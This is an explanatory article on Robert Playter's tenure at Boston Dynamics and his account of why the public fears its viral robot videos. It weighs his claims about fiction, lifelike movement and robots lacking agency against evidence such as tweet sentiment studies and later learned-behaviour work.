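# Robert Playter on public fear of robots and the viral Boston Dynamics videos

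## Playter, Boston Dynamics and the videos that alarmed people

Robert Playter is an engineer who ran Boston Dynamics, a robot maker in Waltham, Massachusetts, from autumn 2019 until February 2026. The company builds machines that walk, run and jump. For most of its history, the public saw them only in short YouTube videos, which tens of millions of people watched. Many loved the videos, many found them frightening, and a good number said both in the same comment. As chief executive, Playter had to respond to that fear, and he attributed much of it to what he called the rogue robot story, the familiar plot in which robots turn on people.

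Playter, a former gymnast at Ohio State University, joined the Leg Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Marc Raibert was building machines that hopped and ran. For his doctoral thesis there, *Passive Dynamics in the Control of Gymnastic Maneuvers* (1993), he studied how gymnasts somersault with a straight body without twisting. They turn about an axis on which rotation is unstable, so a small error should grow into a twist. Playter had assumed that athletes prevent this by sensing and correcting their position throughout the somersault. To test the idea, he built a foot-long wooden doll with arms on springs and a launcher to throw it, according to MIT News' *Aerobatics, running--skill or simple physics?* (1995). The doll twisted several times in each somersault when its arms were locked, but when they could swing on the right springs, it somersaulted several times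 without twisting, even though it had no way to sense or correct its position. A movement that looks skilled, such as a robot's backflip, can therefore come mostly from springs and inertia.

Playter joined Boston Dynamics in 1994, rose to chief operating officer and then succeeded Raibert as chief executive. Wessling (2026), in *Boston Dynamics CEO Robert Playter steps down*, reported his departure on 10 February 2026. The company said he planned to retire, and his last day was 27 February. Its finance chief, Amanda McMaster, stood in as chief executive. In his farewell letter, Playter wrote that the task he accepted in 2019 was to turn an innovation lab into a business that could last and grow. Rohit Prasad, previously head scientist for Amazon's Alexa, took the post on 7 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Boston Dynamics appoints ex-Amazon executive Rohit Prasad as CEO* (2026).

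### The company and its robots

Raibert founded Boston Dynamics in 1992 as an offshoot of MIT, and the American military funded much of the work that first made the company well known. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, paid for BigDog, a four-legged robot with a petrol engine, designed to carry soldiers' gear over ground too rough for vehicles. A larger pack robot followed that could carry 400 pounds, but DARPA had abandoned it by late 2015 because it was too noisy for military use. DARPA also funded the first Atlas, a humanoid robot that appeared in 2013 and was meant for search and rescue. In 2015 US Marines tried an early Spot, the company's four-legged robot, as a scout in a training exercise.

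CBS News' *Boston Dynamics*, a *60 Minutes* report from March 2021, pointed out that BigDog and the pack mule never got past the prototype stage. But Spot descends from them, and viewers who suspected a military past behind the videos were right.

The company has had three owners since. Google bought it in 2013 and ran it more or less as a laboratory. The Japanese investor SoftBank took over in 2017 and began to push for products. The carmaker Hyundai acquired 80 percent in 2021, at a valuation of about $1.1 billion, and moved to buy SoftBank's remaining shares in July 2026, according to *波士顿动力任命AI老将罗希特·普拉萨德为新任CEO* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu. Huxiu puts the company's losses from 2021 to 2025 at about 8.5 billion yuan, or very roughly $1.2 billion. Playter therefore needed people to buy the company's robots as well as watch its videos.

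When the *60 Minutes* crew visited, Atlas was a hydraulic research machine that stood nearly five feet tall and weighed 175 pounds. It had cost tens of millions of dollars to develop and was not for sale. In 2024 Boston Dynamics replaced it with an electric Atlas for factory work, and Hyundai now plans to put 25,000 of these into Hyundai and Kia plants. Spot, often called a robot dog, has been available to customers since 2019. By March 2021 more than 400 were in use, at about $75,000 each. Most did jobs like checking equipment and monitoring building sites, but several police departments were also trying them. Stretch, which CBS News said "may not be that exciting to look at", is a large arm on a wheeled base that unloads boxes in warehouses, up to 800 an hour by Boston Dynamics' figures.

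### "Metalhead" and the open door

In a February 2016 video, a man with a hockey stick knocks a package out of Atlas's grip, and the robot takes a series of violent shoves. Engineers do this to test balance. Charlie Brooker, the creator of *Black Mirror*, a television series of bleak stories about technology, told Entertainment Weekly that there was "something very creepy" in the way the robots in such videos get knocked over, lie there looking pathetic and then slowly get up again. Pockross's *Black Mirror anxiety is real watching 10 robotic dogs pulling a truck* repeats the interview, in which Brooker names the Boston Dynamics videos as a source for the episode "Metalhead". He also drew on the film *All Is Lost* because he wanted a story with almost no dialogue.

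Netflix released "Metalhead", a 42-minute black-and-white episode of *Black Mirror*, at the end of December 2017. A woman named Bella breaks into an abandoned warehouse and sets off a robot guard dog, which hunts her. The dog keeps running after it loses a leg, and it fires shrapnel with trackers inside. The director, David Slade, told The Ringer's *‘Black Mirror’ Watch* (2017) that the makers "were all terrified" of Boston Dynamics' robots, and that he thought of the dog as military hardware used to protect goods. The dog closely resembles the real machine, but Science & Film's *The Dog in Black Mirror's "Metalhead"* found one major difference: the fictional dog carries weapons.

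SlashFilm reports that Brooker had earlier written a version in which a man in a distant country controls the dog. At one point, while Bella is stuck up a tree and the robot is watching her, the operator leaves the controls to give his children a bath. Brooker dropped this as "too on-the-nose". The horror would have been about a person who kills by machine from far away, and Playter's later reply that robots have no agency (that they do not choose their own tasks) would not have answered it.

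On 12 February 2018, about six weeks after "Metalhead" came out, Boston Dynamics posted its door video. A SpotMini, as the company then called the smaller version of Spot, walks up to a closed door and waits. A second one arrives with a jointed arm where its head should be, opens the door and holds it while the first goes through. The video had 8.3 million views after nine days (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2018) and more than 140 million by late 2021. The coverage was alarmed, though half joking. Meyer (2018), in *Boston Dynamics’ Latest Scary Robot Opens Doors for Its Friends*, called the company "the nightmare factory". The *New York Times* reporter Mike Isaac disagreed, writing "The robot dog is a good boy" on Twitter.

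A second video later that month showed a man with a hockey stick trying to keep a SpotMini from getting through the door. This time the company explained, as IEEE Spectrum relayed, that a person off camera drives the robot up to the door, points its hand at the handle and gives a "GO" command before the robot carries on by itself. Three years later, CBS News found that a person still had to tell Spot where a door's hinges were. The first video probably worked the same way, in which case the two robots that looked like animals working together were carrying out tasks a person had set up.

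In October 2018, Boston Dynamics released a video of Atlas doing what the company called parkour, the sport of running and jumping over obstacles. The robot leaps over a log mid-run and bounds up a zigzag of steps without breaking its pace. Fortune (2018) joked that logs would no longer be any help in the robot uprising. People found such footage hard to believe as well as hard to like. IEEE Spectrum's *Boston Dynamics' Atlas Robot Shows Off Parkour Skills* says that its writer, who covers robots for a living, at first mistook the previous year's Atlas backflip for computer graphics.

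Then, shortly before Spot went on the market, ten SpotMinis marched in formation across a car park, pulling one of the company's trucks. Pockross found it terrifying, and wondered whether that was "just because we saw that Black Mirror episode". Earlier videos had frightened Brooker, who turned them into fiction, and that fiction then affected how the next video came across.

### A parody that people took for footage

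In June 2019 a clip spread in which an Atlas-like robot is attacked with a hockey stick, a folding chair, a whip and a gun, then seizes the gun and turns it on its attackers. Corridor Digital, a visual effects studio in Los Angeles, made the clip and put the name "Bosstown Dynamics" in the corner of the picture. Some accounts wrongly say that Boston Dynamics made or posted it. An actor played the robot in a motion-capture suit, which records the wearer's movements, and animators laid a computer-generated Atlas over him. Gizmodo's *That Viral Video of a Robot Uprising Is Fake* pointed out one giveaway, that the man with the hockey stick pulls his blows because he is hitting a person.

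The clip got millions of views on YouTube, Twitter and Instagram. Gizmodo blamed the confusion on shortened copies shared without context. One Twitter user posted a copy as a test of future Amazon delivery robots, though it is unclear whether the user believed this. Most commenters seemed to side with the robot, whether or not they thought it was real.

Corridor made a second parody in October 2019, about a robot soldier on a shooting range. The podcaster Joe Rogan, the film director Neill Blomkamp and the governor of Texas all shared it. Xsens, which made the motion-capture suit, says that several of the well-known people who shared the video believed it, but it doesn't name them and has an obvious interest in how convincing the result looked. Still, PolitiFact found people passing the video off as real in 2022, even though the original had a disclaimer and a scene in which subtitles have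 the robot complaining about bees. Full Fact later checked a video of another computer-generated robot, this one throwing punches, which millions of people had watched under Boston Dynamics' name. Some of the fear that reached Playter's company was about robots it had never built, though nobody has counted how many viewers these videos fooled.

### The dance

The company's biggest hit of the Playter years came out on 29 December 2020. Two Atlas robots do the twist and the mashed potato to "Do You Love Me", a 1962 song by the Contours, then Spot and Handle, a wheeled warehouse robot, join in. WBUR's *Robots With Rhythm* (2020) called the company "infamous for its scary robot videos" and treated the video as a playful way to end a bad year. It drew more than 23 million views in its first week, about three and a half times the daily rate of the door video. Poynter's fact-checkers (2021) still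 found commenters in April who expected the robots to take over the world, and others who dismissed the video as bad computer graphics.

The dance video was real and took about 18 months to make. Raibert told CBS News that the company spent six to eight months on preparation before the technical teams started on the movements. Aaron Saunders, then head of engineering, described the rest to IEEE Spectrum. Dancers and a choreographer, Monica Thomas, put together a routine. Engineers tried each move in simulation and sent it back for changes when Atlas lacked the strength or speed for it. They upgraded some of the hardware to give the robot more power. Filming took two days, much of it spent working out how to move the camera. The robots sometimes stumbled and fell, but the opening two minutes are a single shot.

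People decided every step of the dance in advance, and the robot's own computers kept it upright while it carried the steps out. Atlas ran model predictive control, software that repeatedly uses a model of the robot's physics to predict its motion a short way ahead and picks the forces that will keep it on its planned course without a fall. Atlas's controller used no machine learning at the time. Saunders said that the dance was "not hand-scripted or hand-coded", whereas Eric Whitman, a roboticist who worked on a later Spot dance, said on Boston Dynamics' own site that everything had to be "scripted precisely" and that robots "don't improvise at all". Saunders was referring to the joint movements, which software worked out from the choreography, while Whitman meant the choice and timing of the moves, which people made.

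In ordinary running, people and the robot split the work in a similar way, but the robot does a little more of it. At the workshop, a technician set Atlas's speed and direction by remote control, while the robot's computers worked out where to put each foot and how hard to push. Its cameras found patches of ground it could step on, and the software adjusted its stride to land on them. Raibert called this "athletic intelligence", but said Atlas couldn't go and find you a soda if you asked.

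In August 2021 the company released a longer parkour video, with a balance beam and a backflip, and described the sport as a "sandbox" for trying out new behaviour. BroBible called the video "equal parts impressive and terrifying". Reactions remained mixed well after the era of the old hydraulic Atlas. In 2024 a video of Spot dancing in a fluffy blue dog costume passed two million views in a month, and Deseret News (2024) again found both admiring and disturbed comments.

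### Counting the reactions

In October 2019, around the time Playter took over, Boston Dynamics told Boston.com that its YouTube videos receive "upwards of 95 percent likes over dislikes". The figure is the company's own and is not broken down by video. It appears in *The CEO of Boston Dynamics says it 'really bothers' him*, an interview in which Raibert complained about how many headlines used the word "terrifying".

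Researchers writing in The Conversation in 2021 concluded from Twitter posts that responses to Spot were "significantly less positive than Boston Dynamics would like". They had collected 117,215 tweets, from May 2007 to August 2020, that mentioned the company together with one of its four-legged robots or with words like "dog" or "quadruped". They left out retweets, so that one popular joke would not count thousands of times, and kept the 88,970 tweets in English. Software then scored each tweet as positive, negative or neutral, using a list of words that people had rated for emotional tone and rules for things like negation. The researchers then read the most common emotional words in context to see how far they could trust the scores.

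The raw scores suggest a fairly friendly public, with positive tweets outnumbering negative ones in 103 of the 117 months. February 2018, the month of the door video, was an exception, with 35.5 percent of tweets negative and 28 percent positive. In April 2020, when Spot was in the news for helping hospitals with Covid patients, 55.8 percent were positive. But reading the tweets in context showed that the software overstated how positive they were. It scored sarcasm as praise, as with a tweet about herds of robot dogs roaming the Earth that began "Great, just great", and it did not recognize Skynet as the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Explicit references to fiction were fairly rare. *Black Mirror* came up 1,041 times, in at most a little over one percent of the tweets, and "Metalhead" was named 330 times.

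In the month of the door video, only about 44 percent of the non-neutral tweets were positive, far below the company's 95 percent figure from YouTube. Neutral tweets are excluded here because a count of likes and dislikes also omits people who press neither. Part of the gap arises because the YouTube figure covers all the company's videos, whereas the tweets concern only the four-legged robots and end four months before the dance video. The people counted also differ, since someone who votes on YouTube has usually chosen to watch the video, while many of the tweets came from people passing on a news story, often with the reporter's joke attached. Of 300 tweets containing the word "doomed", 154 quoted a single Engadget article about Cheetah, an earlier running robot.

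Judging by the tweets, I think the larger reason is that people can like a video and still fear what is in it.

Twitter users repeatedly paired "terrifying" with words such as "hilarious", "amazing" and "adorable". One said they loved the robot dogs and welcomed them as humanity's inevitable overlords. The software scored that tweet as positive, and the user would very likely have pressed the like button too.

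## Why people fear the robots, in Playter's account

Anderson Cooper, the *60 Minutes* correspondent, raised this mixture of delight and fear with Playter in March 2021. In a brief reply, transcribed by CBS News, Playter called the rogue robot story "a powerful story" that people have told for a hundred years, but said it was fiction because robots have no agency. When Cooper remarked how easy it is to project human qualities onto the machines, Playter agreed that people do and attributed it to the way the robots move.

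Most of what he said on the subject over the next five years adds detail to those few lines. He gave the longest version in *Robert Playter*, a two-and-a-half-hour interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023. In December of that year he told the US Senate that people also mistake narrow AI, which is good at one kind of task, for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would know and reason as broadly as a person.

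### A hundred years of robot revolts

Playter told Fridman that "we've been taught to be afraid for over 100 years". He traced this to *R.U.R.* (*Rossum's Universal Robots*), the play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek that introduced the word "robot". In the play, first staged in 1921, the robots eventually take over. Playter said people "love to be afraid", so writers have kept entertaining them with the same plot. In PwC's *Boston Dynamics wants to change the world with its state-of-the-art robots*, another interview from 2023, he said the story "sticks in people's brains" and affects how they react when they first see a humanoid or doglike robot.

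The robots in *R.U.R.* do revolt, but only late in the play. A company on a remote island makes them out of artificial flesh and sells them around the world as cheap labour. When workers who have lost their jobs attack the robots, governments give the robots guns to put the workers down, and then use them as soldiers. The robots turn on humanity later, after a company scientist has made some of them more like people. Someone who saw the play in 1921 could have left afraid of rebellious machines, or of the manufacturer and its customers.

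Playter's only evidence that such stories cause the fear was that they are old and popular. Few of the tweets that researchers collected about the company's four-legged robots named a film or series, though people can be influenced by a story without mentioning it. Fiction also has plenty of friendly robots, and Playter himself cited C-3PO and Wall-E to senators as a contrast to *Terminator* and *Black Mirror*. If stories teach people how to feel about robots, the friendly ones should have had an effect too. Stories alone also can't explain why Atlas alarms people so much more than Stretch, which is just as much a robot, so Playter needed his argument about movement to explain the difference.

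### Machines that move like animals

Playter told Fridman that people attribute feelings to the robots because "we've only seen things that move like this that were alive". He thought this was mostly a benefit, because people can grow attached to a machine as they do to a car. But it was also "a bit of a curse", because people then credit the robots with intelligence they don't have.

The lifelike look comes from how the robots balance. Early walking machines constantly resisted tipping, which made them look cautious and stiff. Boston Dynamics let its robots tip and then catch themselves with the next foot, roughly as a person does. Even so, the company took well over a decade to achieve a natural walk. The US Army wanted a humanoid that could walk naturally in a protective suit to test the suit in gas, and Boston Dynamics built a prototype, Petman, in about 2008. People land on a nearly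 straight leg and then bend the knee at once. A straight leg can bend only one way, which complicates the mathematics of control, and the engineers' simplified models of the body sometimes left this out. Playter said he didn't see the walk he wanted until about 2022, when it emerged as a by-product of a new way to develop the control software.

Playter was right on the narrow point that graceful movement is poor evidence of intelligence. Atlas began to walk more like a person because its engineers had found a better way to handle the physics. It understood no more about the world than before. The wooden doll from Playter's thesis is an even clearer case, because it had no computer.

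Resemblance to living things less clearly explains the fear. The electric Atlas moves in ways that no animal can. It gets up off the floor using only its feet, and it reverses direction by turning its torso half a circle while its legs stay put. In CBS News' *How Boston Dynamics upgraded the Atlas robot*, the correspondent Bill Whitaker said "he stands up in a way no human could possibly stand up", still calling the robot "he". In November 2026 the company put Atlas on wheels and had it jump and spin 360 degrees, according to The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot pulls off 360-degree spinning jump on wheels* (2026). If such footage unsettles people, it can't be only because they have seen animals do the same.

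### Backflips and shoelaces

The Senate forum in December 2023 was about AI risk and "doomsday scenarios". In *Written Statement of Robert Playter*, Playter (2023) called a robot doomsday "implausible" and warned senators against the common mistake of assuming that a machine has broad intelligence because it behaves in a surprisingly sophisticated way. Separate narrow AIs can read licence plates, hold a conversation or keep a robot on its feet, but progress in one need not mean progress in the others. He wrote that robot makers knew of no true AGI "or any on the immediate horizon". His example was Atlas, which could do a backflip but "won't tie shoelaces for years or maybe decades".

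Roboticists call this mismatch Moravec's paradox. Tasks that people find hard are often easy for robots, and vice versa. But the example was soon out of date. Nine months later, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that a two-armed robot had learned to tie a shoelace from human demonstrations. The robot was slow, and Popular Science, in *Fancy humanoid robot no longer walks like it urgently needs a toilet*, judged that it did a worse job than some school-age children.

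Atlas has come close to tying a shoe. In August 2025 Boston Dynamics and the Toyota Research Institute presented joint work on learned behaviour in which a copy of Atlas's upper body, mounted on a test stand, tied rope. In January 2026 Whitaker watched a scientist teach Atlas to tie a knot. Europa Press reported in *Boston Dynamics muestra la nueva mano de su robot humanoide Atlas* (2026) that by October the robot had a new hand that can use drills and grinders. The company does not appear to have shown Atlas tying a shoe. Three years on, Playter's forecast may still literally hold for Atlas, but "decades" now looks far too long, and even "years" was too long for robots in general.

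Playter's advice not to extrapolate has held up better than his example. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) found that robots navigate well enough for commercial use but that most work with the hands was still confined to the laboratory. A ByteDance robot could thread laces through eyelets in 83 percent of attempts, but it took about five times as long as a person. Robots from the start-up Physical Intelligence averaged only about 52 percent on a set of difficult household-style tasks, including turning a key in a lock. Most demonstrations used a robot tuned to one task in one setting, and the researchers cautioned against assuming that the skill would carry over to new objects or places.

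Abdullahi (2026), in *Figure's Humanoid Robots Tidy a Bedroom, Hinting at Bigger Home Automation Leap*, reported that in May 2026 two humanoids from Figure AI tidied a bedroom and made the bed in under two minutes without human control. A video of a job done once is weak evidence of how often the robot fails. An earlier Figure video showed a robot emptying and refilling a dishwasher, and The Decoder noted in *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* that the company gave no error rates and didn't say how many attempts the footage took.

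Playter's neat separation between kinds of AI has aged more than the rest of his account. He listed language processing as one narrow skill alongside motion control. Robot makers now connect general-purpose language and vision models to their machines to interpret instructions and plan a job. In January 2026 Boston Dynamics and Google DeepMind agreed to bring Google's Gemini Robotics models to Atlas, according to Boston Dynamics' *Our robotic future*. These models do not make Atlas as intelligent as a person, and its hands are still much less capable than its legs. But someone who sees a humanoid in late 2026 and assumes it has a broadly capable AI may well be right, though that assumption would have been wrong about the Atlas that danced.

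### What "no agency" covers

Playter replied to Cooper in 2021 that robots "don't make up their own minds about what their tasks are" and that they "operate within a narrow bound of their programming". These are separate claims about agency, and both fairly described Atlas at the time, when engineers wrote its control software and a technician steered it.

Atlas now learns many of its tasks from examples. Boston Dynamics' *Large Behavior Models Atlas Find New Footing* describes how a person in a virtual reality headset repeatedly performs each task by controlling the robot. Engineers sort and label the recordings, train a single neural network on all the tasks together, and test it to see which recordings they still need. When Atlas is working, the network receives camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and a written instruction. It predicts the next 1.6 seconds of movement, and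 the robot usually carries out the first half before the network predicts again.

Early versions could not cope when a part fell on the floor or a bin lid dropped shut. The engineers recorded examples of the robot recovering from these mishaps and retrained the network, without changing the algorithm or writing a rule for dropped parts. The robot's limits now depend on the data, and engineers have to find them by testing. During Whitaker's visit, Atlas fell over while attempting a duck walk. Scott Kuindersma, who leads the company's robotics research, welcomed the fall as a chance to learn "something we didn't know about the system", according to The Robot Report's *Boston Dynamics shows Atlas humanoid working at Georgia Hyundai plant* (2026).

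Playter predicted some of this. He told senators in 2023 that robots would learn tasks by watching people "in the not too distant future". By April 2026, the Ohio public radio station WYSU (2026) was reporting on one-armed robots that had watched an instructor toss a ball into a container and then did it themselves. His forecast seems at odds with the phrase "a narrow bound of their programming".

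The claim that robots do not choose their own tasks has held up better. WBUR (2026) reported that an engineer remotely piloted Atlas when it first appeared on a public stage, in Las Vegas in January 2026. But software now chooses more of the steps. Google DeepMind (2025) describes its Gemini Robotics 1.5 model as able to "decide" to break a long task into shorter ones. Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* describes a demonstration in which people wrote chores on a whiteboard and the model selected and ordered Spot's actions. One instruction was to make sure all the shoes by the front door were on the shoe rack. This is similar to going to find someone a soda, which Raibert said in 2021 that Atlas could not do.

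Even when people choose a robot's chores, a robot that decides how to do them can cause harm its owner never intended, without any wish to rebel. In denying that robots have agency, Playter rules out a robot that sets its own goals, but not this kind of harm.

Playter had once said that robots are not the kind of thing that rebels, but by January 2026 he was arguing that they are not yet good enough at anything to be a threat. eWeek's *Boston Dynamics' Atlas Humanoid Robot Enters the Factory Floor* (2026) reports that, when asked about runaway robots, he said "Absolutely not" and added that anyone who saw "how hard we have to work" to get robots to do straightforward tasks would stop worrying about sentience and rogue robots. That reassurance gets weaker as robots improve, and his own company was working to improve them. It also ties the danger to sentience, although a 200-pound robot can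 fall on someone without being sentient.

Playter's point about the slow pace of manufacturing is a better reason not to fear a sudden takeover by humanoids than the robots' clumsiness is. He told both the Senate and CBS News that software can spread very quickly, but somebody has to build each robot and make it reliable and affordable. Hyundai said in January 2026 that Atlas was still years from full-time work.

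### Robots and chatbots

Playter brought a copy of the *Wall Street Journal* to the Fridman interview. It had an article about ChatGPT, illustrated with a scary-looking humanoid and words to the effect of "I will replace you". He thought it "unfortunate" that the paper had used a robot to represent a chatbot, because he saw good reason to be nervous about chatbots, which could spread disinformation, and much less reason to be nervous about robots.

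For Playter, the difference between robots and software like ChatGPT was how easily a person can check the result. If he asks a robot to do a manual task, "I can judge very easily" whether it has done it, but he may have nothing to compare ChatGPT's answer to a theoretical question with. He added that people have long experience of making machines safe, through regulations and certification, but no such experience with software that can spread across the world in an instant.

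The check works well for the jobs his robots did in 2023, such as unloading a truck, because a person can see whether the truck is empty. But a person can check only after the robot has acted, which is too late if it has hurt somebody, and one success is little evidence about rare failures. Playter knew this, and told PwC that the company kept a fleet of Spots walking for about 1,500 hours a week because some faults appear only "after thousands of hours of operation". He also told senators that the emergency stop button, a standard safeguard on industrial machines, is more complicated for a robot with legs. A robot that loses power on a staircase could fall on the person below. Someone who watches Spot inspect a pump can also see that it has done the job, but not where the pictures from its cameras go.

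The contrast Playter drew between robots and software has since weakened. eWeek reports that when a new skill works well in simulation, Boston Dynamics uploads it to a real Atlas and then to every other Atlas. A bad skill could therefore spread in the way Playter feared software could. Language models, which he had considered worrying, now help plan what robots do. He had welcomed that use himself. The week he spoke to Fridman, he had seen a demonstration in which people gave Spot spoken commands through a language tool.

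### Fear of the people in charge

The words on the newspaper picture were about machines replacing workers. A reader who believes an employer would prefer a machine can find them frightening without imagining that robots will rebel. Playter expected jobs to change and compared this to the move from hand tools to farm machinery, but he treated it as a separate subject from the rogue robot story.

Many people who object to the robots are worried about who owns them. Two Los Angeles council hearings in 2023 on whether the city's police should accept a donated robot lasted hours, and the council approved it with no votes to spare. Playter suggested to the senators that opponents perhaps had *RoboCop* in mind, and complained that people who wanted to sensationalize the matter used robots "to divert attention from core issues", such as relations between the police and their communities. But for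 someone who distrusts the police, those relations are the reason to object to giving them a robot. Playter's account leaves out this fear of the robots' owners, which appears in both *R.U.R.* and *RoboCop*, a 1987 film about a corporation that runs Detroit's police force.

Playter told PwC that robots "are not in charge". This addresses the fear of a machine uprising, but it doesn't comfort people who fear whoever is in charge of the robots, because they already believed that robots lack agency. It may make their fear worse, since a robot without agency can't refuse an order, as a soldier or police officer can.

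Playter conceded part of this. When Fridman asked about weapons, he mentioned online videos of people who had strapped guns to robots, and said a highly mobile robot that a remote operator could use to harm somebody "is justifiably a scary thing". He told PwC that there was "a reasonable concern about who will have access to robots". He told the senators about a video of US Marines testing a Chinese-made robot dog carrying a rocket launcher. In each case the danger comes from a person, as it did in the version of "Metalhead" that Brooker dropped.

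Playter did recognize at least one fear that fiction and lifelike movement cannot explain away, the fear of armed robots. He responded with a pledge and a proposed law, which would have banned armed robots from civilian life but not from the military.

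## How the company chose to present its robots

The pledge and the proposed law were part of a wider effort to change how people saw the robots. Playter told PwC that the company was "working hard to portray robots as being helpful". It did this with jokes, friendlier-looking hardware and, eventually, more access for journalists. But it kept releasing footage that some viewers were bound to find creepy.

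### Google keeps its distance

Google owned Boston Dynamics in 2016, when a video showed a man shoving Atlas with a hockey stick. Courtney Hohne, a Google communications director and spokeswoman for its X lab, emailed colleagues about "negative threads about it being terrifying, ready to take humans' jobs". She suggested that they "distance X from this video" and said Google would not comment because "we don't want to answer most of the Qs it triggers". Hsu recounts the emails, which Bloomberg News first reported, in *Google Steps Away from Humanoid Robot PR Problem*.

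The same Bloomberg story revealed that Google's parent company had put Boston Dynamics up for sale. Bloomberg's sources said this was because the walking robots seemed unlikely to become a product within a few years. Some of the public feared the robots, but many YouTube commenters felt sorry for Atlas because they thought the engineers were bullying it, and one parody gave the robot a voice that swore at them. The sympathetic and frightened viewers made much the same mistake, since both treated Atlas as something that could mind being pushed.

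CBS News described Boston Dynamics as "extremely secretive" and said that *60 Minutes* got its cameras into the workshop in 2021 only "after years of trying". The company most likely became more open because it had a product to sell by then and could no longer rely on mysterious clips, as a laboratory can. It later invited CBS News to watch Atlas learn factory work at a Hyundai plant for another *60 Minutes* report.

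### "A little personality"

In a video from early 2023, a man on a scaffold asks for his tools. Atlas finds the bag, throws it to him and finishes with a flip. Playter told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the company wanted to show Atlas handling heavy things, which most rival humanoids weren't yet doing. Tesla had recently announced its own humanoid, and Playter said the competition had energized his staff.

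Playter said that having Atlas look around for the bag also gave the robot "a little personality", which was entertaining and might in the long run help people and robots work together. But he had just admitted to Fridman that a robot that charms people also tends to seem cleverer than it is. In the video, Atlas seems to hear a request, search for the right object and work out how to deliver it, and little in the video helps viewers tell the acting from the engineering.

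Playter was more careful in conversation. Fridman recalled seeing a Spot in a cowboy hat wander around the company's offices, apparently unsupervised, with "a kind of sense of sentience to it". Playter replied, "I'm going to stop way short of the sentience." He explained that the robots in the corridors were following programmed routes as a reliability test.

Playter didn't think the company should try to stop people from anthropomorphizing its robots. Staff had no firm rule about whether a robot was "it", "him" or "her", and he thought attachment to a machine could be good "as long as we manage what that interaction is". He also thought expressive movement had a practical use, because a factory worker should be able to tell from Spot's body that it is about to turn or needs help. But he doubted that charm was enough, and pointed out that most companies that started by making a robot cute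 had not survived.

The same thinking influenced Spot's optional arm. "We made the hand look a little like a head," Playter said, so that people could identify with it. The hand also works somewhat like a head, since it contains a camera that the robot uses to find what it is reaching for. But an earlier arm of this kind opened the door in the alarming 2018 video, and the robot looked alive largely because the arm resembled a head on a long neck.

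### The takes that nobody sees

David Robert, then Boston Dynamics' director of human-robot interaction, told Robotics & Automation News (2025) that the company did not use "computer-generated imagery or other editing tricks" in its videos. He added that "sometimes we even show our failures!" Playter had told Fridman that there were lots of videos of Atlas trying and failing to jump onto a high box, and that "we don't always release those videos". He also said the team "definitely broke a few robots" while working on the backflip.

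These statements are compatible, because a video can be entirely real and still give a false idea of how often the robot succeeds. Playter gave an example from the BigDog years, when the company took the robot to Thailand and filmed it walking along a beach and into the sea, to beach music. Nobody cleaned it properly afterwards, and by the time it got home the salt water had corroded it, which the film did not show.

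Christoph Bartneck, who has worked in robotics research for about 25 years, called the dance and parkour videos "puffery" in *Where Are The Robots We Were Promised?* (2024), a talk he gave in a bar. Puffery is the legal term for the kind of exaggeration that advertisers are allowed. Bartneck agreed that the robots did what the videos show, but objected that they did it in a tightly controlled setting and failed "a hundred times" before the take that the public sees. The number is a figure of speech, but the failures were real by Playter's own account. The NESS's *New Generation of Electric Robots* (2024) similarly complained that viewers know they are seeing the best take but not how many attempts came before it.

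Bartneck's other example was a Super Bowl commercial in which Spot appears to drink beer and give a security guard relationship advice. The commercial was advertising beer, so it doesn't contradict what Robert said about the company's own videos. Few viewers would believe that a robot drinks beer, but they might more easily believe that it can hold a conversation.

Boston Dynamics was more open about failures with its customers than with the public. Playter told PwC that after a trial of Stretch, the company gave the customer a report on what had worked, what had failed and what it was doing about the failures. He said this was hard "because you have to admit weakness in front of the customer", but that it built trust when the customer later saw the problem fixed. The company gave the public no such report with the Atlas videos. Playter wanted people to understand that robots are much less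 capable than they look, and the failed takes would have been some of his best evidence.

### A lamp for a head

In April 2024 the company retired the hydraulic Atlas and introduced the electric one in a video. The robot lies face down, bends its legs backwards past its hips, rises to its feet and spins its head around to face the camera. Live Science ran the headline "Watch Boston Dynamics' newest Atlas robot wake up in the creepiest way possible". The company posted the video with the words "We promise this is not a person in a bodysuit", very likely a dig at Tesla, which had introduced its own humanoid with a dancer dressed as a robot.

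The interviewer in IEEE Spectrum's *Boston Dynamics’ Robert Playter on the New Atlas* told Playter that the video was "slightly uncomfortable to watch, which I'm sure was deliberate", and asked why he had chosen it. Playter did not say whether the discomfort was intended. He said the joints would make the robot efficient, since it could turn around without taking a series of steps. He added that the engineers had noticed that with such joints "we could get up like this!", and that the company wanted to share the excitement. SlashGear's *Boston Dynamics' Atlas Robot Just Got A Major Upgrade* reports that he later told *60 Minutes* that robot builders should not limit themselves to what people can do, "but go beyond".

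That is a good reason to build the joints but a weaker reason to introduce Atlas with them. Many people found its entrance in the video creepy, and the choice is odd given the care the company took to give the same robot a reassuring head. In a passage of the IEEE Spectrum interview that efyu_lemonardo copied to a gaming forum in *Boston Dynamics retires Atlas unveils new Atlas*, Playter said that early designs with a more human head "always looked a little bit threatening or dystopian". The company deliberately chose a nonhuman shape, borrowing from the hopping desk lamp in Pixar's logo. Playter wanted "a friendly place to look", with lights and movement to indicate what the robot was about to do.

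The company's designers have since described these choices in more detail in Boston Dynamics' webinar series *Trends in Robotics*. In March 2026 the company's head of industrial design said that many companies want their robots to look like the ones people grew up with, which usually means "a movie prop, or a costume". He wanted Atlas to look like a piece of equipment. The production model has a padded ring of light where a face would be, which he called "a face without becoming too literal". The designers had wanted the robot to nod when somebody walked in, then doubted whether the nod was worth an extra motor. They kept the joint because Atlas needed it to see its own feet.

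At the July session, Mario Bollini, who leads the company's work on human-robot interaction, called Atlas "a very robot y robot" that is not supposed to seem human. But he and his colleague Leland Hepler, a former Disney animator, spent much of the hour discussing ways to make it expressive. A robot could draw back slightly before a big movement, as animated characters often do, so that people know what is coming. Hepler said people start to believe in a robot if it looks at the right person at the right moment and speaks well, and that "most of the illusion is somebody's brain filling in the rest". He also wondered whether Atlas should look down or touch its face while it is processing something, so that people would know it hadn't broken.

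Boston Dynamics had advertised the session by arguing that people will trust predictable robots rather than robots that look human. A glance towards a box before Atlas reaches for it fits that aim well, because it shows a nearby worker what the robot is about to do. A thoughtful hand to the chin fits less clearly, because although it would accurately signal a delay, it would also suggest that something like a person is thinking, a belief Playter had called a curse.

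### Paintballs and guns

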